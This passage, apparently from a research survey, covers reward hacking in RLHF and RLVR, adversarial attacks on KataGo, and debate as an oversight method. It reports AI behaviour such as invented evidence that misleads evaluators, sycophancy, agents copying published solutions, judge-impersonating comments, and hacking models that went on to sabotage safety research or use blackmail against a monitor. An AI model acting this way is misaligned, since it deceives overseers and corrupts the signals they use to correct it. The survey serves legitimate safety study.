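| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

False positives rose by about 24 points in reading and 18 in programming. Random guessing between two answers has an error rate of 50%, so the readers began only slightly better than chance and, in one set-up, finished worse than chance. Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, so the result was not caused by a few gullible people. Evaluators also kept trying. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540).

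The evaluators' comments help explain the change. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence for wrong answers, but after RLHF the invented evidence was more relevant and persuasive. In one case the model made up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. Before RLHF, the model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, which made the error easier to notice.

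After RLHF, the programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious errors that people look for first. Evaluators relied more on their own simple tests, and incorrect programs often passed all of them. One such program passed 26.8% of the full tests. The pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the first test its evaluator wrote.

As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with the oracle reward and had people evaluate the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, which shows that the training procedure worked. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and false positives increased far less than under the substitute rewards. The reading model's arguments became unconvincing because the reward did not encourage good explanations, and evaluators often chose "unsure". For programs, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence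 matched the facts better.

This control is the study's best evidence that the reward was responsible, since the rest of the procedure stayed the same. It also complicates the contrast between human and automatic verdicts, because code computed both programming rewards. The two simple tests were as exact as the full set in what they checked, but they were misleading because they checked too little. Wen and colleagues had modelled the simple tests on human habits, so this part of the experiment simulates preference training without using a learned judge.

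Because the models were small and the time limits strict, it is hard to say how large the effect would be for a current model and a careful expert. Better judges alone may not solve the problem, since stronger models can also make subtler mistakes. The misleading answers were also difficult to detect automatically. The researchers tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, but it did little better than guessing on the programs from ordinary RLHF. A similar probe had been almost perfect at detecting flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it.

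A related problem appeared in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI explained that May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, tests with a small number of users had looked favourable, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Because OpenAI had used users' approval both to train the model and to decide whether to release it, that approval could not serve as an independent check on the result.

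### Remedies and what they need

Most remedies try to make the reward model more accurate on the answers the policy now writes. The direct way is to have judges compare the policy's latest answers, train the reward model on the new comparisons, and then continue training the policy.

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate that splitting a total training distance d into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, would make the final gold score b × d × ln k higher than in a single run. At the distance where a single run would peak, four rounds would give about 2.4 times its gain. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. They expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

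Fresh labels can also cover only part of the shift in the data. Tang and colleagues show that the coverage coefficient, which limits how much a reward model's error can grow, is at most the product of two factors. One measures the change in prompts and the other the change in answers. If both are 2, the error could grow fourfold. Labelling the policy's latest answers to the old prompts brings the second factor back towards 1 but leaves the first unchanged. If users now ask different questions, the judges need to label answers to those questions too.

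Above all, the new labels have to be right. If the judges dislike padding, fresh labels would quickly correct a reward model that overrates it. They would help much less on the reading task of Wen and colleagues, where evaluators accepted at least 65% of the wrong answers after RLHF. Such judges need more time, more expertise, or help finding the flaw, for instance from an opposing model in a debate.

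Another approach, which takes fewer resources, is to estimate when the reward model is unreliable. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists this among the main lines of work, along with targeted retraining and merging several models into one. One version trains several reward models, called an ensemble, and treats disagreement between them as a warning.

In the earlier example with two answers, suppose three reward models all score the correct answer 1, but score the flattering one 2, 2 and 0.5. With β at 0.2, a policy trained on the average score would choose the flattering answer 58% of the time, compared with 94% under a single model that scored it 2. Training on the lowest of the three scores would reduce this to under 1%. Using the lowest score is cautious, but it can also make the policy less likely to choose a good, unusual answer that one model underrates.

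An ensemble of reward models needs members that make different mistakes. Random errors and odd guesses about unfamiliar answers often differ between models. But if all the models learned from judges who like flattery, they would probably all overrate flattering answers, and their agreement would look like confidence. A larger reward model may likewise imitate the judges more accurately without correcting their bias.

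Because the signal will eventually mislead, developers can stop training early, before it does much harm. DeepSeek's 400-step limit is an example. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the peak came at a similar point for both policy sizes, so a developer might be able to locate it with a small policy and reuse the result for a larger one, although two sizes are little evidence. The theory of Aouad and colleagues also gives a rough guide, but its quantity p is hard to measure for real prompts.

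Noticing when quality stops improving requires a measure that training has not already influenced. DeepSeek had one in its Codeforces results, although these could reveal damage only to programming and similar skills. For advice or creative writing, the available measure is usually another human or LLM verdict. If a team had used evaluators' approval to decide when to stop Wen and colleagues' training, it would have seen approval rise and continued. Only the answer keys and the full unit tests showed that correctness had hardly changed.

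## Where an automatic winner still goes wrong

Deciding the winner automatically avoids the inconsistency and personal tastes of human judges, but a policy trained this way can still be much worse than its results suggest. Sometimes the check accepts wrong answers, as the two simple tests did in Wen and colleagues' programming task. In other cases the rules are right, but the training games are too similar to expose the policy's weaknesses.

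### Rising reward, falling correctness

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, use two quantities to describe a faulty verifier. The acceptance probability p is the chance that the verifier accepts one of the policy's answers, and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. An accepted answer earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0, so the average reward is p. They assume the verifier never rejects a correct answer, so the policy answers correctly with probability p(1 − q).

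Suppose that during training p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and q from 0.1 to 0.5. The reward goes up by 30 points, but correct answers fall from 45% to 40%, and accepted errors rise from 5% to 40%. At any moment in training, correctness is falling if

p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p).

The left side is the rate at which wrong answers displace correct ones among the accepted answers, and the right side is the gain from accepting more answers. If p and q rise steadily in the example, correctness first rises to 46% and then falls, so an early test would show only the improvement.

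Whether q grows depends on how the policy learns. A simple policy might choose among three answers: one correct, one wrong but accepted, and one rejected, each with its own adjustable score. Training raises the scores of the two accepted answers in proportion to how often the policy already gives them, so the more common one becomes even more common relative to the other. For this policy, q grows only if more than half of the accepted answers are already wrong.

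The same parameters produce all of a language model's answers, so an update that makes correct answers more likely can raise the probability of accepted errors even more. Moya and colleagues call this correctness-to-hack leakage, and it lets q grow from a low starting point. A second effect, hack bias, strengthens as q rises because accepted errors then contribute more of the reward that drives each update. In a simulation of a simple learning problem, correctness rose along with the reward when q started at 10%, rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and fell from the beginning when it started at 50%.

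They also tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on replacing a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two correct but earlier ones wrong. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The experiment shows how far correctness can fall, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice, because the researchers planted the shortcut and first trained the model on a mixture in which 30% of the answers were wrong but passed the verifier.

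### Why the training record is not enough

Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can detect wrong answers that the verifier has accepted from the training record alone, even if the record includes every answer, probability and gradient. Their argument compares two training runs with the same verifier, starting model and random choices. Every accepted answer is correct in one run, but some are wrong in the other. The rewards are the same in both, so the updates and all later answers are too.

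The record doesn't show which accepted answers are wrong, so knowing that some are wrong isn't enough to fix the problem. No automatic correction based on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers, because an update that removes errors under one assumption about which answers are wrong would remove correct answers under the opposite assumption. The KL penalty has the same limit, since it uses only the policy's probabilities and the verdicts.

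The proof concerns a monitor that knows nothing about the task except the verdicts. Someone who understands the task can read an accepted answer and find the mistake. In the proposed repair, an audit supplies this missing information by revealing whether a particular accepted answer is really correct. The training algorithm then adds a correction to each update:

correction = −λ × (gradient of the audited errors' probability, minus its component along the reward gradient).

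The constant λ sets the correction's strength. For small steps, removing the component along the reward gradient keeps the correction from changing how fast acceptance grows. Since every accepted answer is either correct or wrong, any reduction in accepted errors is then a gain in correct answers. If acceptance rises by one point and accepted errors fall by two, correct answers rise by three.

In the digit task, auditing every accepted answer brought correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them brought it to 95.2%. The formal guarantee applies only when the audits cover all the accepted errors and the correction is strong enough. The audits were exact and took little effort because a program could check every digit. On a task where only an expert can tell that an accepted answer is wrong, auditing a quarter of the accepted answers could bring back much of the work that the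 verifier was supposed to save.

### Ordinary bugs and deliberate-looking shortcuts

A leaky test suite does not always damage the policy. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks with two rewards. One used the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other used roughly 100 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang registered the main predictions in advance and ran each version with five random seeds.

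The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but on new tasks the policy trained on the stronger tests led by only 0.2 points, with an upper bound of 0.75. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the weak tests and failed the strong ones, and found that about 48% contained real bugs. The other mismatches came from faults or ambiguities in the tests.

In Moya and colleagues' terms, q was above zero but did not grow. The share of wrong programs among the rewarded ones was already at its long-run level in the first few steps, and the untrained model made the same mistakes. Each task's tests missed different bugs, so there was probably no general trick to learn. The models were small and trained for only 400 steps, although an 800-step run also showed no growth.

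Zhang cites work in which RLVR tolerated random errors in up to 15% of verdicts with little loss. But a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time, so its errors are more like a bias that all judges share.

Larger models have found shortcuts that work across many tasks. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studied puzzles in which a model must find the general rule behind a set of labelled examples. It reports that reasoning models trained with RLVR, including GPT-5, often gave up looking for the rule and produced output that merely fitted the examples, while models without this training, such as GPT-4o, did not take this shortcut. Harder puzzles and longer reasoning made the shortcut more common.

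A stricter check caught answers that listed memorised labels instead of stating a real rule. It tested the same answer on a disguised version of the puzzle with the same logical structure, where a real rule still works but a list of labels fails. In controlled training runs, the ordinary check produced this shortcut and the stricter one eliminated it, which is good evidence that the ordinary check was the cause.

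Coding agents have more opportunities to exploit the scoring, because they can explore the computer they work on. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of language-model agents in 147 environments and made 305 fixes to 114 of the environments' code repositories during the run. The most widespread fault, found in 60 environments, was feedback to the agents that included some form of the reference answer. In other cases, agents recovered a published solution instead of writing their own.

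Blocking one source of solutions often led agents to another. After the team removed solutions from the history of one collection of coding tasks, agents in 24 of 66 audited sessions got the original code or its fix from the internet. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The reward therefore depended heavily on access to the solution, even though the tests may have accurately measured whether the code worked.

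### Does reward hacking spread?

A model that learns to cheat on tests may also start to misbehave elsewhere. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to hack its coding tasks later sabotaged safety research and pretended to share its developers' aims. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the broader effect by training Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and a prompt that hinted at ways to cheat.

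In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it ended up doing so almost every time. It also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, such as one where it could frame a colleague for misconduct and another where it could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being introduced. There was no such change in runs where the model never learned to cheat. A separate language model judged the behaviour, using the same method for every version of the trained model, so an error common to all of them would not explain the difference.

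One remedy was to say in the training prompt that reward hacking was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated on the tests, but its scores for broader misbehaviour were close to those of models that had never cheated. Jose and Stastny mention another replication that found no measurable benefit from such prompts. Training the model beforehand on about 56,000 synthetic documents with the same message made it speak favourably of reward hacking, learn it faster and end up more misaligned than without the documents.

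The effect seems to depend on the model's associations with cheating, not just on rewards for wrong answers. The buggy programs in Zhang's experiment looked like honest attempts, so there is less reason to expect the same effect from them, though Zhang did not test this. It is also uncertain how far hacking learned in one kind of task carries over to another. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of hacking in a controlled coding environment, describes generalisation beyond code as an open question.

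### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes ways to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, almost every time. KataGo learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does, and it has this weakness even though Go's exact final count leaves no weak tests to exploit.

The researchers trained an adversary to play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary started with a randomly initialised network and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. It had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could query KataGo's network in any position. The adversary's tree search used that network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas in ordinary self-play the search predicts the opponent's replies with the player's own network.

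An untrained adversary would lose every game against KataGo and learn little, so training began against an early, weaker version. Each time the adversary won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version, and eventually to one that searched more before each move.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind on points under the scoring rules it had trained with, then passed too, which ended the game. The adversary trained with 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. After the researchers forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 of its games.

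They repeated the attack on the protected program and found a deeper weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of opposing stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

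This cyclic attack also worked against the original program without the passing rule. In the table, the amount of search is the number of visits, or simulations, KataGo ran before each move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The researchers estimated that KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move. At ten million visits, a single move can take more than an hour on good consumer hardware. The adversary evidently still won most of its games against KataGo at that setting, though its win rate is uncertain by about 12 points in either direction. The adversary used only 600 visits per move, and its training took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

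Most amateurs could beat the adversary at Go, although it beat a program that beats professionals. It also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs it had not trained against.

People could use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a win for a human professional. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games in one series. Other players reproduced the attack against several programs.

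### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and lost all 50 games against a later network using just 32 visits per move. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved networks, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different cyclic attack.

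*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on newer networks, along with two other defences. One of these alternated attack and defence over nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it could resist the latest adversary, playing 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. A new version of the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo.

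The remaining defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network evaluates the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misevaluates a ring that stretches across it. A transformer can compare distant points directly. The team trained its transformer from scratch by self-play and estimated that it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits per move.

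Newly trained adversaries beat all three defended programs, even when those programs used 65,536 visits per move:

| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions (May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three adversaries used some form of cyclic attack. Another adversary found a new trap, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This adversary trained with 6% as much compute as its target and won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but it did much worse when KataGo searched more.

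The defences helped. After the nine rounds, KataGo usually beat every earlier adversary, and attacking it with high levels of search took more compute than attacking the original. But it learned to resist particular versions of the attack without fully learning the general idea. The versions barely differ to a human player, and a novice can quickly learn to defend against them.

The transformer result rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play as a likely explanation. Large cyclic groups are rare in games between two copies of the same program, so the network gets little training in evaluating them, and neither copy has learned to exploit the other's mistakes.

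In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) later alternated convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On 24 games from the first KataGo study, this cut the success rate of the cyclic attack from 70.4% to 23.9%. This is only partial evidence of progress, because they did not train a new adversary against their network, and KataGo's defences had all resisted known attacks more easily than new ones.

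KataGo switched its self-play to transformer networks in August 2026. Its public ratings show that the new networks are stronger, but these ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, so a blind spot that all the networks share would not lower any of their ratings.

### What the equilibrium guarantee requires

Perfect play exists in Go, and an idealised form of self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. The proof assumes that each player can find a best reply to the other's strategy, that the process runs long enough to converge, and that the players learn what to do in every position an opponent could create. Real training meets none of these conditions in Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions. KataGo's current run has produced 5.4 billion training examples from 106 million games, so the network has to estimate the value of almost every position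 from similar ones.

Self-play does little to correct a model's bad guess about a rare position. Suppose a model makes a losing mistake in a position that arises in only one self-play game in 100,000. Fixing the mistake would hardly affect the model's average result, so training does little to fix it, but an adversary that can bring the position about every time would win every game.

The coverage coefficient from Tang and colleagues' analysis of reward models gives a sense of how much KataGo's error could grow, since its network also learned its estimates from examples. If a type of position goes from appearing in one in 100,000 games to appearing in every game, the coefficient is about 316, and the network's average error could grow by up to that factor.

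Self-play can also fail to converge because strategies form cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. Wang and colleagues cite an argument that such cycles matter less in real games as players become more skilled. Their results are a reason not to rely on that argument, because amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs.

### Fictitious play and leagues

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, deals with cycles by training the policy to beat the average of all past strategies instead of only the latest one. Suppose the policy starts with rock in rock-paper-scissors and changes its move whenever two replies are equally good. It plays rock once, paper twice, and then scissors, rock and paper three times each. The latest move keeps cycling, but the mix over these 12 rounds is four rocks, five papers and three scissors, which is close to a third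 each.

If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, an opponent can gain 1 per game from a player who always chooses paper, but at most 0.08 from one who plays that mix. The average improves even though the latest strategy does not. In zero-sum games with a finite number of strategies, the average in fictitious play always approaches an equilibrium. But nobody can compute an exact best reply for Go, and keeping an average of many large networks takes a lot of computing resources.

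DeepMind's AlphaStar used a more practical version of the idea to reach Grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, training a league of policies instead of a single one. The main players faced their own copies and saved versions of other league members, and played more often against opponents that tended to beat them. Separate players called exploiters trained to find the main players' weaknesses, so they did not need to be good all-round players. Saved copies of the exploiters stayed in the league so that the main players would not forget how to beat them.

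The KataGo adversary is much like an exploiter, except that KataGo did not originally train against it. The nine rounds of attack and defence added one line of exploiters, which was not enough to make KataGo robust. A league could search for a wider variety of attacks at once. Both KataGo studies mention league-style methods as possible remedies for Go, but neither tested them. Finding attacks was already the bottleneck in the nine-round experiment, where it took 18 times as much compute as training the defender.

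### Measuring the worst case

Win rates against a program's own copies measure average strength among similar players, whereas these attacks reveal its exploitability. For each policy π, exploitability is

(best possible opponent's average result against π) − (that opponent's result if both sides played perfectly).

If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, and the players take each colour equally often, two perfect players would average zero. An opponent that beat KataGo at 4,096 visits in 97.3% of games averaged 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946, close to the maximum of 1. KataGo's exploitability at that setting was therefore about 0.95 or more, even though it played at a superhuman level against ordinary opponents.

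An attack gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better adversary might win more. One of the adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained against the nine-round defender won 4% of games at 4,096 visits. That result alone would have made the defence look successful, but another adversary won 42% of games against the same defender with 16 times as much search. A claim that a program is hard to exploit should specify how much compute the attackers used and whether they could adapt to the defence.

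Exact calculation is possible only in small games. Some methods for games with hidden information are designed more directly to keep the worst-case loss low. Programs using one of them, counterfactual regret minimisation, have beaten professional poker players, but the method is hard to scale to games with as many positions as Go.

### Inspection, audit and attack

The best way to look for a weakness depends on where it is. Here, inspection means reading the rules or code, an audit means comparing a sample of results with a better standard, and an attack means deliberately searching for failures.

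| Weakness | Inspection | Audit | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check accepts wrong answers | Finds some gaps in the code | Finds errors in the sampled answers | Finds errors before a policy does |
| Self-play covers too little | Finds nothing wrong with the rules | Rarely meets the position in ordinary games | The most reliable method |
| A human judge has a bias | Finds little, as the judge may not know of it | Works if there is a better standard | Works, but needs a better standard to recognise success |

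A faulty check is usually the easiest problem to examine, because developers can test the check without training anything. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing the verifier, which means feeding it many automatically generated answers to see whether it accepts any wrong ones. Zhang audited the tests by running 16 programs per task from the untrained model through both sets. Wrong programs passed the weak tests largely on the same tasks where training later rewarded wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

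Some faults emerge only when a capable policy searches for them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a dedicated agent that attacked the training environments before use. The developers fixed the faults it found and reran it until it could no longer succeed in any environment. As with KataGo, this shows only that one attacker failed. Zarov and colleagues also audited their environments before training, but still audited tens of thousands of sessions every few days during training.

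A human judge's bias is harder to fix than a bug in code, but not necessarily harder to exploit. Ordinary RLHF already amounts to an attack on the judge, because it optimizes the policy for whatever earns approval. A successful attack is harder to detect when the judge is human. If an adversary beats KataGo, the final score shows that KataGo blundered, but a misled judge approves the answer, and others can find the mistake only if they have a more reliable way to check it.

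## Debate: self-play before a judge

Debate keeps the self-play loop but replaces the rules that decide the winner with a judge. An opponent can point out a mistake before the judge approves it. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, when language models were too weak to try it, according to Quanta Magazine. The case for it therefore rested on theory and a toy experiment. Researchers have since tested debate on much stronger models, and one test compares an automatic verdict with a judged one on the same task.

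### Following one line of argument

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the whole exchange before choosing a winner. The model needs an opponent only during training and can answer questions without one afterwards.

Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. One debater, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no reply that could change the judge's mind. If Alice had switched to Hawaii instead of objecting to Bali, Bob should have won, because Bali was a good enough counter to Alaska.

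A complete comparison of the two destinations would also cover beaches, prices, the season and much else. A debate follows only one path through this tree of arguments, but each debater has a reason to steer it towards the other's weakest point. If both play well, the outcome is evidence about the whole tree.

This reasoning depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, honesty is the best strategy, and at a Nash equilibrium both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. In their toy experiment, the judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When two debaters chose the pixels to support rival answers, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. But these debaters could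 only choose which real pixels to reveal, whereas a language model can make up evidence.

### How much a limited judge can settle

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, makes the argument more exact. Suppose the judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, it can answer the class of questions called P. If a model supplies a solution and the judge only checks it, they can settle the questions in NP, such as whether a large sudoku grid has a solution. Each further round of argument and reply lets debate settle questions at the next level of difficulty.

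The judge can settle any question in PSPACE if the debaters play perfectly and the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. Examples include playing Go perfectly when the number of moves is limited, and counting a huge collection of objects that are easy to check one by one.

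Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. In a small version of their example, Alice claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six. Alice must divide her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks a half where the count is wrong. They repeat this until one number remains.

| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for its two halves | True counts |
|---|---|---|
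| 0 to 15 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 |
| 8 to 15 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| 12 to 15 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 14 to 15 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

Alice has now committed to the claim that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. The judge only had to check that each pair of counts added up to the previous claim, and then test one number. With numbers of up to 100 binary digits, there would be about 10^30 candidates but only 100 halvings. If Alice gives true counts throughout, Bob can never choose a half whose count is false.

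The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so they know the true counts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this allows debates that an honest model could win only by searching through every possible solution. They designed protocols in which, if a problem takes T steps to solve, the honest debater needs only a little more time, proportional to about T log T, even if its opponent has unlimited power. The judge consults a person a fixed number of times, however large T is. The model must still be able to write out reasoning that people could verify if they had enough time.

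An honest debater may also know that a claim is false but be unable to locate the error. In the prime game, Bob might know that the total is too high but not which half contains the mistake. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, because a dishonest debater can spread one error across a very long argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) credits a later protocol, prover–estimator debate, with progress on the problem. Guan and Hou trained language models with that protocol in *When Debate Fails* and found misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

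Training may not lead models to play honestly, even where honest play would win. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) therefore argues that debate research should focus on what models can learn, since the PSPACE result concerns only what a judge can certify.

### Experiments with a hidden text

The first convincing results with language models came from reading comprehension. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues gave the debaters a science-fiction story that the judge could not see. Each debater defended one of two answers and could support it with quotations, which a program checked against the story. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge can ask questions.

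| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive without training them, by generating up to 16 arguments and selecting the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. This raised the judge's accuracy in debate but lowered it in consultancy, where no opponent could answer a persuasive argument for the wrong side.

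Some of the gain probably came from showing the judge parts of a hidden text rather than from helping it reason. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics and logic, with language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Consultancy is also a weak baseline, as the researchers acknowledge, because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

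In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) again used hidden stories, but they trained the debaters. They trained Llama-3-8B with a form of DPO on debates between copies of itself, rewarding each speech according to how confident a GPT-4-Turbo judge would be in that side at the end. This training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training a consultant to persuade the same judge brought no such improvement.

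*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a partial explanation for the mixed results on tasks where the judge sees everything. The study tested five pairs of models on programming and visual logic puzzles, without training them, and let the critic agree or disagree with a proposed answer. Debate made the verdicts more accurate in three pairs and had no effect in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairs is a small sample, but the need for a better critic makes sense, since a critic who knows no more than the judge has little to add.

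### One task, three signals

None of these experiments trained the same model with and without a judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did so at Google DeepMind, using a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. Its task was to solve competition mathematics problems similar to those of the AIME. Half of the problems were for training and half for validation. The team compared three reward signals:

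- **An answer checker (RLVR).** The solution earns 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise.
- **A judge alone (RLAIF).** Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that receives no training, reads the solution and decides whether the final answer is right.
- **The same judge with a critic.** The policy writes a solution as Alice and then, with a different prompt, a critique as Bob. The judge reads both before deciding.

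The judge votes eight times on each solution, and Alice's reward r is the share of votes in favour. Bob receives 1 − r, so if six votes go to Alice, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25. Averaging the votes reduces only the random part of the judge's error. The judge model solved 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so for most of training a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

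The team measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge that guesses has an MCC of about 0. If 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 6 of the 30 wrong ones, the MCC and the average reward are both 0.69. If Alice then learns to write more persuasively without solving any more problems, the judge might accept 67 right answers and 21 wrong ones. The average reward would rise to 0.88, while the MCC would fall to 0.36. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC during training as the sign of reward hacking.

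| Training signal | Peak validation accuracy | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | 77.3% | Levelled off |
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward rose |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer checker. That is only two percentage points, and it is based on three training runs without the critic, four with it and one with the answer checker. The team estimates a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but warns that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

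The difference after the peak matters more, because tasks that need a judge usually have no answer key to show when to stop training. Stopping at the wrong time would have done much less harm with a critic. With the judge alone, Alice learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or from Bob. About 90% of solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Alice also declared some problems flawed, and the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

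Debate also trained more slowly. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained Alice to write solutions. Slower training could account for some of the delay in reward hacking, but it is less likely to explain all of the benefit. When the team matched each player against earlier and later versions of the other, both seemed to have stopped improving after about 40% of training, yet accuracy held up.

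A test with a weaker judge gives more direct evidence that the arguments helped. The team turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems on its own. Its verdicts were most accurate when Alice could reply to Bob, less accurate with only a critique, and least accurate with the solution alone. With Alice's reply, the weaker judge was nearly as accurate as the stronger judge in ordinary debates.

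In another experiment, competition without argument did not help. The judge compared two solutions to the same problem and chose the better one, much as in a preference game. The policy exploited this judge faster than it exploited the judge that read a single solution, because the comparison also rewarded qualities other than correctness.

The answer checker also had a weakness. The gap between rewards on training and validation problems was much larger than with the judge, and it widened further when training used only a fifth of the problems. Kenton and colleagues do not fully understand why, but suggest that a trick for persuading the judge works on almost any problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If they are right, the judge's smaller gap is not an advantage in itself, because a comment that impersonates the judge would get as much reward on a new problem as on a training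 problem.

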